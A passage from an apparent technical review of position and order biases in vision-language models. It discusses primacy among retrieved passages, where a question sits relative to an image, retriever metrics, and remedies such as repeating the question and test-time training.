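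The researchers then removed the image from their original prompts and changed nothing else. The table gives the advantage of the first position over the last in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InfoSeek | 16.5 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | E-VQA | 26.4 | 29.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | InfoSeek | 17.9 | 19.2 |

The gaps didn't shrink, so the researchers withdrew their claim about images. The difference between the two tests must come mostly from the questions and passages. The new comparison shows that these models have strong primacy without any image, but it doesn't show that an image weakens primacy, because only the first of the three increases is distinguishable from zero.

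The size of the gap without an image is also hard to interpret. Without a photograph, the question "Who operates this station?" could apply to any of ten passages about stations. Relying on the first passage is then a reasonable guess, which could enlarge the gap. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek fit this explanation. Removing the image lowered its accuracy by 4.0 points when the gold passage came first, but by 15.1 points when it came fifth and 10.1 when it came tenth. On E-VQA, however, removing the image didn't clearly change accuracy at any position.

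### Moving the image and reordering the distractors

In the standard prompt, the first passage is also the one nearest the image. To test whether this proximity causes the first passage's advantage, the researchers moved the image after all the passages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on InfoSeek. They had decided in advance to reject the explanation if the advantage kept at least three quarters of its size. The advantage grew slightly, from 16.5 to 18.6 points.

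Moving the image did affect accuracy at the other positions. Accuracy fell by 10.5 points with the gold passage fifth but by only 3.2 with it tenth, now next to the image, so accuracy became higher at the tenth position than at the fifth. With the gold passage fifth, the model missed 67 questions after the image moved that it had answered correctly before. It also missed 66 of these when there was no image. Moving the image may therefore reduce accuracy in a similar way to deleting it, perhaps by making it harder for the model to match the image to a passage further down.

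When the gold passage comes later, the first passage is normally the retriever's top-ranked distractor, so the model might choose it because it closely matches the question rather than because of its position. To separate these explanations, the researchers fixed the gold passage in tenth place and arranged the nine distractors in ranked order, in reverse order and at random. They then counted how often the model's wrong answers copied each distractor.

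In reverse order, the least similar of the nine distractors came first and the most similar came ninth. Of the 190 answers that Qwen2.5-VL-7B copied from distractors, 73 came from the first and 7 from the ninth. If position and similarity made no difference, each distractor would have supplied about 21. On E-VQA, 52.1 per cent of the copied answers came from the first distractor and 5.5 per cent from the ninth.

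The random arrangement suggests that similarity also matters a little. In that arrangement, the most similar distractor supplied 18.8 per cent of the copied answers on InfoSeek and 16.8 per cent on E-VQA, against 11.1 per cent expected by chance. The researchers report that the model chose this distractor about as often as chance predicts, but they averaged the random arrangement with the reverse one, which always put it in a bad position. Position had a much larger effect than similarity, with the first position supplying over 46 per cent of the copied answers on both datasets.

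### A second correct passage

A model could favor the first passage because its use of passages declines steadily down the list, or because the first position has a special advantage. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers took 240 InfoSeek questions for which the retriever had found at least two passages containing the answer. They put one or two of these passages in a list of ten and measured the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

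| Places of the correct passages | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1st | 50.8 |
| 5th | 37.5 |
| 10th | 34.6 |
| 1st and 10th | 53.8 |
| 1st and 5th | 51.3 |
| 5th and 10th | 41.7 |

Scores were 9.2 points higher with one correct passage in first place than with two in fifth and tenth place. When the first passage was correct, adding a second correct one in fifth or tenth place raised scores by 0.4 or 2.9 points, and neither gain was distinguishable from zero. Most of the advantage therefore comes from being in first place. Both correct passages nearly always came from the same Wikipedia article, so the test doesn't cover questions that require combining facts from two sources.

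These experiments changed the inputs of trained models, so they can't identify what causes the advantage. The calculations for untrained networks predict primacy among the documents in a prompt, but training on ranked search results could also teach a model this preference.

### Where other studies find a U

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who is in the Spotlight*, ran a similar test and report a U-shaped curve. They gave four models a question with three pieces of evidence, one of which contained the answer. The evidence was text passages from MS MARCO, charts from ChartQA, or images paired with text from VEGA. They repeated each test ten times with different random choices. The table shows accuracy in per cent when the piece containing the answer came first, second or third.

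| Model | Text passages | Charts | Images with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53.2 / 49.6 / 50.8 | 59.1 / 55.1 / 55.9 | 50.6 / 46.0 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 41.8 / 38.1 / 38.8 | 48.6 / 47.9 / 51.1 | 38.9 / 35.4 / 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 32.0 / 29.9 / 31.0 | 22.6 / 21.0 / 20.2 | 25.0 / 22.7 / 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 50.8 / 45.1 / 46.8 | 73.3 / 70.6 / 81.3 | 75.6 / 70.2 / 74.6 |

Ten of the twelve curves are lowest in the middle, while two of Llama's fall from first place to last. The U is also very lopsided for text, where first place was best for every model and last place beat the middle by only 0.7 to 1.7 points. The text results are therefore closer to "Lost at the End" than the two descriptions suggest. Accuracy recovered most with charts, where GPT-4o was 10.7 points more accurate with the gold chart last than in the middle.

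To compare the strength of the bias, Yao and colleagues define a Position Sensitivity Index:

PSI_p = (average of the p highest accuracies) − (average of the p lowest accuracies)

Suppose a model has accuracies of 80, 67, 60, 66 and 78 per cent at five positions. With p = 1, the index is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, which is the position gap written as a fraction. With p = 2, it is 0.79 − 0.63 = 0.16. A higher p makes the index less dependent on a single unusual position. Like the position gap, the index can't distinguish a U-shaped pattern from primacy. With p = 1, it would be 0.165 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which shows primacy on InfoSeek, and 0.107 for GPT-4o, which shows a U-shaped pattern on charts.

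Yao and colleagues found that the index rose with the number of charts. For GPT-4o it went from 0.107 with three charts to 0.152 with twenty, and for Qwen2-VL-7B from 0.032 to 0.137. They describe the rise with the formula

PSI_p = α ln(k) + β

where k is the number of items and α is the slope. They report slopes between 0.030 and 0.040 for all four models. A least-squares fit to their own table gives a wider range, from 0.022 for GPT-4o to 0.061 for Qwen2-VL-7B, so the bias clearly grows but not at one common rate.

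Chance may account for some of the growth, because the gap between the best and worst noisy scores tends to widen as the number of scores increases. If every position had the same true accuracy and each measurement had a random error of 1 point, about the variation across the ten repetitions, the expected gap would be 1.7 points for three positions and 3.7 for twenty. The measured increases of 4.5 to 10.5 points are larger than this 2-point increase, but a comparison between lists of different lengths should subtract the gap expected from chance.

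Yao and colleagues also conclude that mixing images and text makes the bias worse. Compared with text alone, the index for mixed evidence was 1.0 point higher in MiniCPM, 0.9 higher in Llama, 0.1 higher in Qwen2-VL and 0.3 lower in GPT-4o. The differences are small, and the text and mixed tests used different questions, a flaw that led the "Lost at the End" researchers to withdraw a similar claim.

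### Why the shapes differ

The shapes most likely differ because different kinds of material moved. In "Lost at the End" only text passages changed places, while in the tests by Yao and colleagues, the clearest recoveries at the end came when images moved. *Mitigating Vision Text Order Bias in Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports a U-shaped curve when only the images move, with accuracy highest when they come before or after all the text. Similarly, Wu and Albreiki found that in retrieval models, text encoders favored the beginning, while image encoders often favored both ends. Still, Llama's accuracy on charts fell steadily, so moving images doesn't produce a U in every model.

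The position of the question may also contribute to the primacy effect. The question came right after the last document in the 2023 experiment, but right before the first passage in "Lost at the End". Repeating the "Lost at the End" experiment with the question after the passages would show how much of the effect depends on the question's position.

The type of distractor can change the strength of the bias. When Yao and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL-7B five images and gradually replaced related charts with unrelated pictures, both accuracy and the index fell. "Lost at the End" used the retriever's highest-ranked wrong passages, which are easy to mistake for the right one, and this may be one reason its gaps were so large. Even with three passages, its models lost 7 to 18 points when the gold passage moved from first to last place, more than any model lost in the text test by Yao and colleagues.

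Some models favor the end of the retrieved text. In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) gave two medical VLMs (MedGemma-4B and CheXagent-8B) a chest X-ray and five retrieved radiology reports. The models' reports shared the most wording with the last part of the retrieved text, and accuracy was highest when the relevant evidence appeared only in the final fifth. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test because the researchers grouped cases by where the evidence happened to be instead of moving it within the same case, so the groups may have differed in difficulty.

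Jung and Wang also show that retrieved text can cause errors even when it raises the average score. Retrieval raised MedGemma's average from 63.8 to 66.3 per cent, but the model then failed on 13.6 per cent of the cases it had got right from the X-ray alone, even though the retrieved text always included the correct report.

### Changing what the retriever supplies

"Lost at the End" tested three ways to take advantage of the first position's value on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without retraining the model. Each changed which passages the system retrieved or how it ordered them, and none gave a clear improvement.

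The first was to diversify the passages. Retrievers often return several passages that repeat one another, and a method called maximal marginal relevance tries to avoid this by choosing them one at a time. At each step it picks the passage with the highest value of

λ × (similarity to the question) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the closest passage already chosen)

With λ = 1, only relevance counts, and lower values put more weight on variety. The researchers selected lists of five and ten passages from the retriever's top fifty, with λ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The best of the six combinations gained 1.0 point on InfoSeek, but all six confidence intervals included zero.

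Reversing the order of the distractors didn't reliably help either. With the gold passage last, it raised accuracy by 2.4 points on InfoSeek and lowered it by 3.2 points on E-VQA, but neither change was distinguishable from zero. This is unsurprising, because a distractor still comes first in either order.

The third remedy was an oracle test, which uses knowledge of the right answer to see how well a perfect system could do. The researchers took 254 InfoSeek questions for which the retriever had placed a gold passage in its top ten. The model answered 47.6 per cent correctly with that passage in its original place. Moving the passage to first place raised accuracy to 50.8 per cent, and moving it to last place lowered accuracy to 42.1 per cent. The gain of 3.15 points has an interval of −0.4 to 6.7, so it may be zero, but the loss of 5.5 points is statistically distinguishable from zero.

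The oracle gain is much smaller than the 16.5-point gap in the main experiment because a good retriever already puts many gold passages near the top. Cuconasu and colleagues similarly found that changing the order of real search results rarely made a measurable difference for text.

Yao and colleagues report more success with two remedies for Qwen2-VL-7B on charts. Arranging the evidence symmetrically raised average accuracy from 49.2 to 55.4 per cent, and prompting the model to treat all positions equally raised it to 53.6 per cent. The index fell only slightly in both cases. These gains need confirmation, because the researchers describe the test as using five charts, but the baseline accuracy and index match their results for three. In those results the model scored only 51.1 per cent with the gold chart in the best position, so moving the chart couldn't by itself raise accuracy to 55.4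 per cent.

### Is recall the wrong target?

Developers often judge a retriever by recall at k, the percentage of questions for which at least one correct passage is among the top k. When k is 10, a correct passage in tenth place counts as much as one in first. "Lost at the End" calls this the wrong measure for systems that use retrieved passages to answer questions about images. It recommends rewarding retrievers only for putting the correct passage first, and improving how the model uses the passages instead of adding more retrieval.

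Their main experiment supports part of this advice. With ten passages, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 16.5 points less accurate on InfoSeek when the gold passage was last, a difference that recall at ten does not measure.

The oracle test doesn't support giving up on recall. Its gain of 3.15 points is 8 more correct answers out of 254. A test of that size can reliably detect only gains of about 5 points or more, and detecting a 3-point gain would take around 650 questions. If the true gain were zero, that would count equally against the advice to put the correct passage first.

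An even bigger problem is that the test included only questions for which the retriever had already found a correct passage. For the other 242 of the 496 questions, the top ten passages included no correct one, and for 142 of these, neither did the top fifty. Reordering the ten passages can't help with those questions, but better recall could. In *VELD-QA*, too, strong 2026 models lost the most when the retriever missed a necessary page.

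Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *mRAG*, seem at first to provide better evidence against recall. They tested the older Qwen2-VL-7B on the same two question collections. On E-VQA, the correct article ranked first for 66.4 per cent of questions and in the top five for 80.8 per cent. Giving the model five articles instead of one therefore raised recall by 14.4 points, but accuracy fell by 0.2 points according to one automated judge and by 2.1 according to another. Hu and colleagues conclude that a system should supply only the most relevant document.

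But they raised recall by adding more articles, which also added distractors. Both effects can be roughly estimated from the results of "Lost at the End". On E-VQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 70.2 per cent with the gold passage alone, 64.0 with it first of five and 48.6 with it in the middle of five. Suppose it scores 20 per cent when the gold passage is missing. Adding four passages then gains 28.6 points on the 14.4 per cent of questions where they supply the missing evidence, and loses 6.2 points on the 66.4 per cent where the first passage was already correct. Each effect comes to about 4.1 points of overall accuracy, so they cancel. A retriever that found more correct passages without lengthening the list would avoid this loss.

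Hu and colleagues also found that correct passages further down the ranking are still useful if the model reads them separately. In this method, the model reads one document at a time. If the document seems relevant, the model drafts an answer and checks it against the text. Otherwise, it moves on to the next document. Compared with using only the top document, this raised accuracy on E-VQA, as judged by GPT-4.1, from 41.8 to 45.7 per cent for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 35.4 to 40.7 per cent for LLaVA-OneVision. Some of the gain may come from the checking, and the extra steps take more time and computing power. But such a system can use a correct document in fifth place, so recall at five remains a sensible target for its retriever.

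For a model that reads the whole list at once, a measure that combines recall and rank would fit the evidence better than either alone. Mean reciprocal rank, which Hu and colleagues also report, scores a question 1 if the first correct passage is in first place, 1/2 if it is in second and 1/10 if it is in tenth. They raised this score on E-VQA from 0.69 to 0.72 by having Qwen2-VL-7B reorder the top five results before answering. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on InfoSeek with the gold passage in tenth place was still more than half its accuracy with the passage in first, which suggests that mean reciprocal rank penalizes low ranks too heavily.

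## A question placed before or after an image

When a prompt contains one image and one question, putting the question first usually leads to worse answers. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, call this the question-first paradox. Question-first seems the better order because, under the causal mask, image tokens can attend to the question only if it comes first. An early question could therefore guide what the model looks for as it processes the image. The developers of most open models already recommend putting the image first, but they don't explain why.

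This effect is separate from the advantage of the first retrieved passage. *Lost at the End* (2026) found that the first passage kept this advantage when the image was moved after the passages.

### The two orders compared

Abhinandan and colleagues gave five open models the same system message, image and question, and changed only the order of the image and question. They used three collections of questions. POPE has 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Winoground has 400 groups, each with two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. NaturalBench has 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions, and the answer to each question differs between the images.

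The NaturalBench and Winoground results are given as group accuracy, which counts a group as correct only if the model gets all four combinations in it right. A model that guesses at random between two answers gets a whole group right one time in 16, and one that always gives the same answer never does. Group accuracy also magnifies differences. Putting the question last instead of first raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on single NaturalBench combinations by 3.9 points, from 75.3 to 79.2 per cent, and its group accuracy by 8.1 points.

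The table gives group accuracy on NaturalBench in per cent and the gap (question last minus question first) in percentage points. The POPE gap is the difference in ordinary accuracy.

| Model | NaturalBench, question first | NaturalBench, question last | Gap | POPE gap | Winoground gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.0 | 35.1 | 8.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2 | 27.7 | 17.5 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
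| InternVL3-8B | 27.6 | 35.5 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 23.2 | 22.6 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Four of the models did worse on all three collections when the question came before the image. The largest gap on NaturalBench was 17.5 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first. For Gemma-3-27B, none of the three gaps was distinguishable from zero.

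The effect also appeared when the model could answer in its own words. On 2,000 open-ended questions from VQAv2, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 81.1 per cent with the question before the image and 83.4 per cent with it after.

Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found gaps of 6.1 to 26.1 points between the two orders in ordinary accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The largest gap was for InternVL2-8B on MMStar, a set of questions that are hard to answer without the image. The model scored 61.6 per cent with the image first and 35.5 per cent with the question first. It scored 29.2 per cent with no image, so it gained little from the image when the question came first.

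### What an early question does to the image

One possible explanation is that the early question doesn't change how the model represents the picture. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this with the logit lens. A model normally applies its output layer only at the last position. The logit lens applies that layer to other vectors, such as an image token's vector halfway through the network, to show which words each is closest to.

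In one example, the question was whether an adult was chasing a child. With the image first, patches of the picture decoded to words such as "boy" and "running". With the question first, some of the same patches decoded to "ahead" and "chase", but the model still gave the wrong answer.

The researchers also compared each image token's vector with the one it had when the model saw the image alone. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, was 0.91 with the question after the image and 0.86 with the question before it. The causal mask hides a later question from the image tokens, so the drop from 1 to 0.91 comes only from the system message before the image.

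An early question therefore changes the image tokens, but the researchers' term "steering" may suggest a more precise effect than they measured. They closely analysed only one image, a picture of a living room, using one question about the television and one about a cat. Only about 5 per cent of the change depended on which question they asked, and the change spread over the whole picture instead of concentrating on the television or the cat. The decoded words, however, did depend on the question.

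### Cutting the answer off from the question

If the model represents the picture well, the error must arise later. Abhinandan and colleagues measured how much attention the last position gave to the question in each layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. Attention to the question peaked at 0.068 when the question came first and 0.148 when it came last. Attention to the image peaked at 0.237 with the question first and 0.094 with it last. The researchers concluded that an early question influences the image tokens but is too far from the answer for the model to use it properly.

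These figures come from 150 image-question pairs that the model got right with the question last and wrong with it first. Selecting such pairs makes the difference easier to see but also exaggerates it, so the averages for all questions could be closer together. The low attention is also only correlated with the wrong answers, and something else about the question-first order might cause both.

The researchers therefore removed the connection, using a method called attention knockout. In all 36 layers, they set the attention scores between the last position and the question tokens to minus infinity, which makes those attention weights zero. They did the same for the image tokens, and for a random stretch of text of the same size. This time they used 250 yes/no pairs picked without regard to the model's answers. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

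| Tokens the last position could no longer attend to | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.4 | −5.6 |
| Image | −9.6 | 0.0 |
| Random text | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Removing direct access to the question lowered the score by 5.6 points when the question came last, but had no effect when it came first. The prompt, the parameters and all the other connections stayed the same, so the removed connection must have caused the drop. As a control, the researchers removed access to a random stretch of text, which did not have the same effect.

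Even with the cut, information from the question can reach the last position indirectly. The prompt ends with a few more tokens, such as an instruction to answer yes or no, which can attend to the question, and the last position can attend to them. The researchers say this is why accuracy with the question last fell only part of the way towards chance, from 58.8 to 53.2 per cent.

In a question-first prompt, every image token comes after the question and can attend to it, so information about the question can reach the last position indirectly through many more tokens. The last position may get the question from the image tokens, in which case cutting it off from the image would remove both. When the question comes last, the question tokens have already attended to the image and could pass on what they took from it, which would explain why cutting the direct connection to the image did not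 hurt performance. The knockout result is therefore compatible with a simpler description, in which the last position reads mainly from the nearer block, which carries information about the other.

The sample also hardly showed the paradox. Before any cut, accuracy was 57.6 per cent with the question first and 58.8 per cent with it last, a gap of 1.2 points. The experiment is good evidence that the two orders use different connections, but weaker evidence that this difference causes the larger gaps in the full collections.

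### Image size

If distance from the answer is the problem, a larger image should widen the gap between the two placements, because it puts more tokens between an early question and the answer. Abhinandan and colleagues tested this by shrinking 916 large NaturalBench images to a range of sizes. The gap grew from 5 points with 64 image tokens to 8 points with 324, but didn't grow further with larger images.

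The researchers consider this a successful prediction. The early part of the curve fits the prediction, but image size affects both how clear the picture is and how far the question is from the answer. Accuracy with the question first kept rising as the images got larger, even though the question moved further from the answer.

In another test, they kept the image equally clear but put two or three copies of it after the question, which doubled or tripled the number of image tokens between the question and the answer. Accuracy was 27.0 per cent with one copy, 28.1 with two and 28.0 with three. The extra copies may have helped the model in other ways and hidden some harm from the added distance, but distance seems to matter little beyond a few hundred tokens.

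Gemma-3-27B, the model without a gap, is the largest of the models and the only one whose image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. The researchers can't tell which of these differences matters. Gemma 3 also uses relatively few tokens per image, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3-VL still had a 5-point gap with only 64 tokens per image.

### Copying a vector from one order to the other

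Gupta and Gandelsman looked for the layers in which errors arise when the question comes before the image. They used activation patching, which copies part of one run of a model into another. They ran InternVL2-8B on the same image and question in both orders. At a chosen layer, they replaced the last position's vector in the question-first run with the one from the image-first run, then ran the remaining layers as usual. They counted how many answers this corrected among questions the model had answered correctly only with the image first. MMStar had 487 such questions.

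Patching before layer 17 corrected few answers. The share of answers corrected rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then leveled off on all of the researchers' three collections. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMStar. The researchers conclude that the failure is concentrated in a narrow band of middle layers.

The part of the curve after the rise is expected, because the answer depends only on the last position's vector after the final layer, so copying that vector would correct every one of these answers. The start of the rise is more informative. In the image-first run, the last position's vector evidently contains the information needed for the answer by about layer 20. If the patch comes earlier, the later layers still use question and image tokens from the question-first run. Those tokens could have gone wrong well before layer 18, and patching only the last position wouldn't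 reveal it.

The researchers also retrained different blocks of five layers. Every block they tried between layers 5 and 24 recovered more than 25 of the 26 points that InternVL2-8B had lost on MMStar. The middle layers did best, but only by about one point. This supports the idea that the model can be corrected in many places, and it doesn't narrow down where the fault is.

### Moving the image through the text

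The image can also go somewhere inside the text. In *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Gan, Song and colleagues moved it from the beginning to the end in ten equal steps, using four open models. Accuracy was higher with the image at either end than in the middle, and generally higher with it before all the text than after. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 62.2 per cent across eight collections with the image first and 53.4 with it last. In the one clear exception, the 3-billion-parameter version did 3.5 points better with the images last on MuirBench, whose questions involve several images.

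They attribute the U shape to two opposing advantages. When the image comes first, all the text can attend to it, and the model can combine the two thoroughly, as it learned to do in training. When the image comes last, it is next to the answer. An image in the middle has neither advantage in full.

The evidence for the dip in the middle is weaker than for the difference between the two ends. It rests on the plotted curves, because a table of exact results for the middle position repeats the end position's figures to the second decimal on all seven datasets it covers, presumably by mistake. The image positions are also set as fractions of the text's length, so the image can land inside a sentence or the list of options, and some of the dip could come from interrupting the text.

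### A choice without any generated text

In September 2026, TypeSafe AI introduced Jev, a type of model that picks from a list of options without writing anything. It processes the prompt once and picks the option whose letter scores highest as the next token. *Where the Image Sits* (Zhang, 2026) applied this method to seven ordinary VLMs, four of them from the Qwen family. The test used 300 questions from each of six collections, with the image in four natural places. The table shows accuracy and the share of choices that differed from those made with the image first, both in per cent.

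| Place of the image | Choices changed | Accuracy, all models | Qwen models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction | – | 70.8 | 74.5 | 65.8 |
| Between instruction and question | 4.2 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 65.7 |
| Between question and options | 18.5 | 67.4 | 73.4 | 59.4 |
| After the options | 41.0 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 35.3 |

The effect occurs even when the model generates no text. This isn't very surprising, since most of the tests by Abhinandan and colleagues and by Gupta and Gandelsman also took a single word or letter as the answer. Moving the image from the beginning to the end changed 41 per cent of the choices and lowered accuracy by 18.6 points. On a test with 26 breeds of cats and dogs, the accuracy of the three models outside the Qwen family fell from 57.4 to 4.3 per cent, about the level of guessing.

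Zhang checked whether the order or labels of the options could explain the result. Giving the options different letters left the share of changed choices at 41 per cent. When Zhang showed the model one option at a time, 42.3 per cent of choices still changed on the two collections tested. Zhang also replaced the picture with a gray field in four models. This removed the effect in two models on questions about satellite photographs, but in none on questions about everyday photographs. On the everyday questions, moving the gray field changed 18.7 per cent of Qwen3-VL-4B's choices, compared with 13.0 per cent for real pictures. Part of the effect must therefore come from the layout of the prompt rather than the content of the picture.

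Larger versions of Qwen3-VL lost less accuracy. The drop was 13.3 points in the 2-billion-parameter version, 10.3 in the 4-billion version and 3.5 in the 8-billion version. If that trend continues in larger models, size alone could largely explain why Gemma-3-27B was unaffected.

On average, accuracy in this study fell steadily as the image moved later in the prompt. Gan and colleagues found a U instead, and the choice of places probably explains much of the difference, since Zhang's four places never interrupt a sentence. Zhang also tested the image at different fractions of the way through the text. In 18 of the 42 combinations of model and collection, accuracy was lower with the image three quarters of the way through than at the end, and 13 of these 18 involved Qwen models. The most extreme case was Qwen2.5-VL-7B on satellite photographs, with an accuracy of 35.3 per cent with the image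 at the start, 14.3 at three quarters and 30.0 at the end. Whether a U appears therefore depends on the model, the task and exactly where the image divides the text.

### Distance or combination?

The studies offer two main explanations. Abhinandan and colleagues think the model processes the image well but can't use a distant question. Gan and colleagues think it combines image and text less well when the text comes first. Gupta and Gandelsman's results are compatible with both, because they identified the layers at which the last position gets the information it needs, but not why it sometimes doesn't get it.

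Most of the results fit either explanation, since text after the image is nearer to the answer and can also attend to the image. In Zhang's test, for example, placing the image between the instruction and the question did no harm, but placing it after the question and options did a great deal of harm. The harm evidently depends on whether the question and options follow the image, not on whether the image comes first in the prompt.

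A few results favor the second explanation. Tripling the number of image tokens between the question and the answer didn't lower accuracy. Zhang's models did worst when the image was only four to six tokens from the answer, so placing the image close to the answer doesn't help much either.

*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Cheng, Zhang and Qiu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that image and question need to interact. The researchers modified three small models so that the image and the question had the same starting position and neither counted as first. In one version, image and question tokens couldn't attend to each other, and only the tokens after them could combine the two. Letting them attend to each other raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on A-OKVQA, a collection of questions about photographs, from 56.5 to 79.9 per cent. InternVL3.5-4B improved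 from 53.9 to 71.8 per cent, but LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed.

Training is the most likely reason only the image-first order works well, since developers train most of these models mainly on prompts that start with the image. The causal mask doesn't explain the difference by itself, because the later block can attend to the earlier one in either order. In question-first prompts, the image tokens would have to carry the combined information, and few training examples require this. LLaVA-1.5's constant "Yes" looks like a model's response to unfamiliar input.

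To test whether the errors come from distance or from the order of image and question, an experiment could keep the question after the image but put a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text between the question and the answer. Accuracy should fall to the question-first level if distance is the cause, and hardly change if order is.

### Closed models and other mixtures

None of these experiments swapped image and question in a closed model such as GPT or Claude. The nearest evidence comes from *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026), which put several pieces of text and several images in six orders and counted a question as unstable if the verdict on the answer changed at least once. This happened for 24 per cent of questions with ChatGPT 5.5, 25 per cent with Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 26 per cent with Claude Opus 4.7. Some of these changes may be random, because a model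 can give different answers to the same prompt. The researchers didn't measure how often that happened for this type of material.

In *OMHBench* (2025), the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash varied by up to 12.5 points across the six possible orders of text, speech and image. That is the largest of many possible differences, so the typical one is smaller.

The position of the instructions also matters. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) paired images with text that contradicted them. Qwen2.5-VL relied more on the image either when it came first or when it came last, depending on whether the instructions moved with the evidence. Swapping the order of an image and a block of text that contains both evidence and instructions can therefore give a misleading result.

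### Asking twice

If putting the question after the image gives better answers and putting it before gives a more relevant representation of the image, a prompt can do both. Abhinandan and colleagues call this echoing. They also tried a longer prompt that gives the image and then the question, twice. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only one image, so it can't take the longer prompt. The table shows group accuracy on NaturalBench in per cent.

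| Model | Question last | Question before and after | Image and question twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1 | 35.0 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.7 | 19.1 | 27.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 35.5 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 12.3 | 12.0 | – |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.6 | 25.3 | 25.5 |

Repeating the question closes the gap almost completely in three of the four models that have one, and closes about half of it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The repetition adds only about 27 tokens to a prompt of 2,370.

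Putting the question both before and after the image, rather than only after it, made no difference to Qwen3-VL's score on NaturalBench and slightly lowered its score on the open VQAv2 questions, from 83.4 to 82.1 per cent. The extra copy did help on Winoground, where Qwen3-VL improved from 31.8 to 37.5 per cent and Gemma-3 from 20.8 to 25.3. It may help because the early question changes the image tokens, or simply because the model gets the question twice. Testing a prompt with both copies after the image would show which.

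The second copy has to contain the full question. With a short cue in its place, Qwen3-VL scored only 29.2 per cent on NaturalBench, and up to 120 padding tokens made no difference. Repeating the question has had mixed results in text-only models. In the 2023 tests by Liu and colleagues, it made models almost perfect at looking up a random string but hardly changed how well they answered questions from documents.

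Repeating the image as well gave the best results on Winoground, with 40.3 per cent for Qwen3-VL and 31.8 for Gemma-3. These scores are about 9 and 11 points higher, respectively, than those from the better of the two single orders. The abstract gives a larger gain of up to 19 points, which it describes as an improvement over the best single order, but that figure is relative to the question-first prompt. The longer prompt needs twice as much memory and almost four times as much attention computation to read.

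The researchers suggest that a second copy of the image helps because each image token in Qwen3-VL can attend only to earlier parts of the picture, while tokens in the second copy can attend to all of the first. Shuffling the patches of the second copy did no harm, which is consistent with this explanation. Gemma-3's results fit it less well. Its image tokens can already attend to the whole picture, yet it gained 6.5 points on Winoground from the second image, more than Qwen3-VL's 2.8.

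The models scored 35.2 per cent when the prompt ran question, image, question, image, question, and 37.4 per cent when it began with the image. This again suggests that they do best with the order used in their training.

### Training on each question

Gupta and Gandelsman correct the question-first order by briefly training the model on every question it receives, a method called test-time training. The model first computes its probabilities for the answer options in both orders. A training step then adjusts a few middle layers so that the question-first probabilities p_Q move towards the image-first probabilities p_I. The quantity that it reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

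D = Σ p_I ln(p_I / p_Q)

where the sum runs over the options. If the image-first order gives two options 0.7 and 0.3 and the question-first order gives them 0.4 and 0.6, D is 0.18. It would be 0 if the two agreed. The method needs no correct answers. After three to five steps the model answers, and the researchers restore its original parameters before the next question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

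| Model | Questions | Image first | Question first | Question first, trained | Image first, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6 | 35.5 | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 62.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | AI2D | 83.6 | 64.5 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1 | 45.3 | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8 | 60.0 | 64.1 | 68.4 |
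| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.5 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9 | 44.9 | 64.4 | 65.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6 | 65.5 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI2D | 88.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 | 88.5 |

Training closed most of the gap between the two orders in nearly every case. It worked much less well when the researchers treated them as equally reliable and moved each towards the other. InternVL2-8B then scored only 45.3 per cent on MMStar instead of 61.5.

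The method has to run the image-first prompt to get its target, and that prompt's own answer is usually at least as good as the corrected one. The practical benefit is therefore limited to the improvement in the image-first answers, which is between 0 and 1.2 points. InternVL2-8B's gain of 0.7 points on MMStar's 1,500 questions is about ten more correct answers, and it required several rounds of training on every question.

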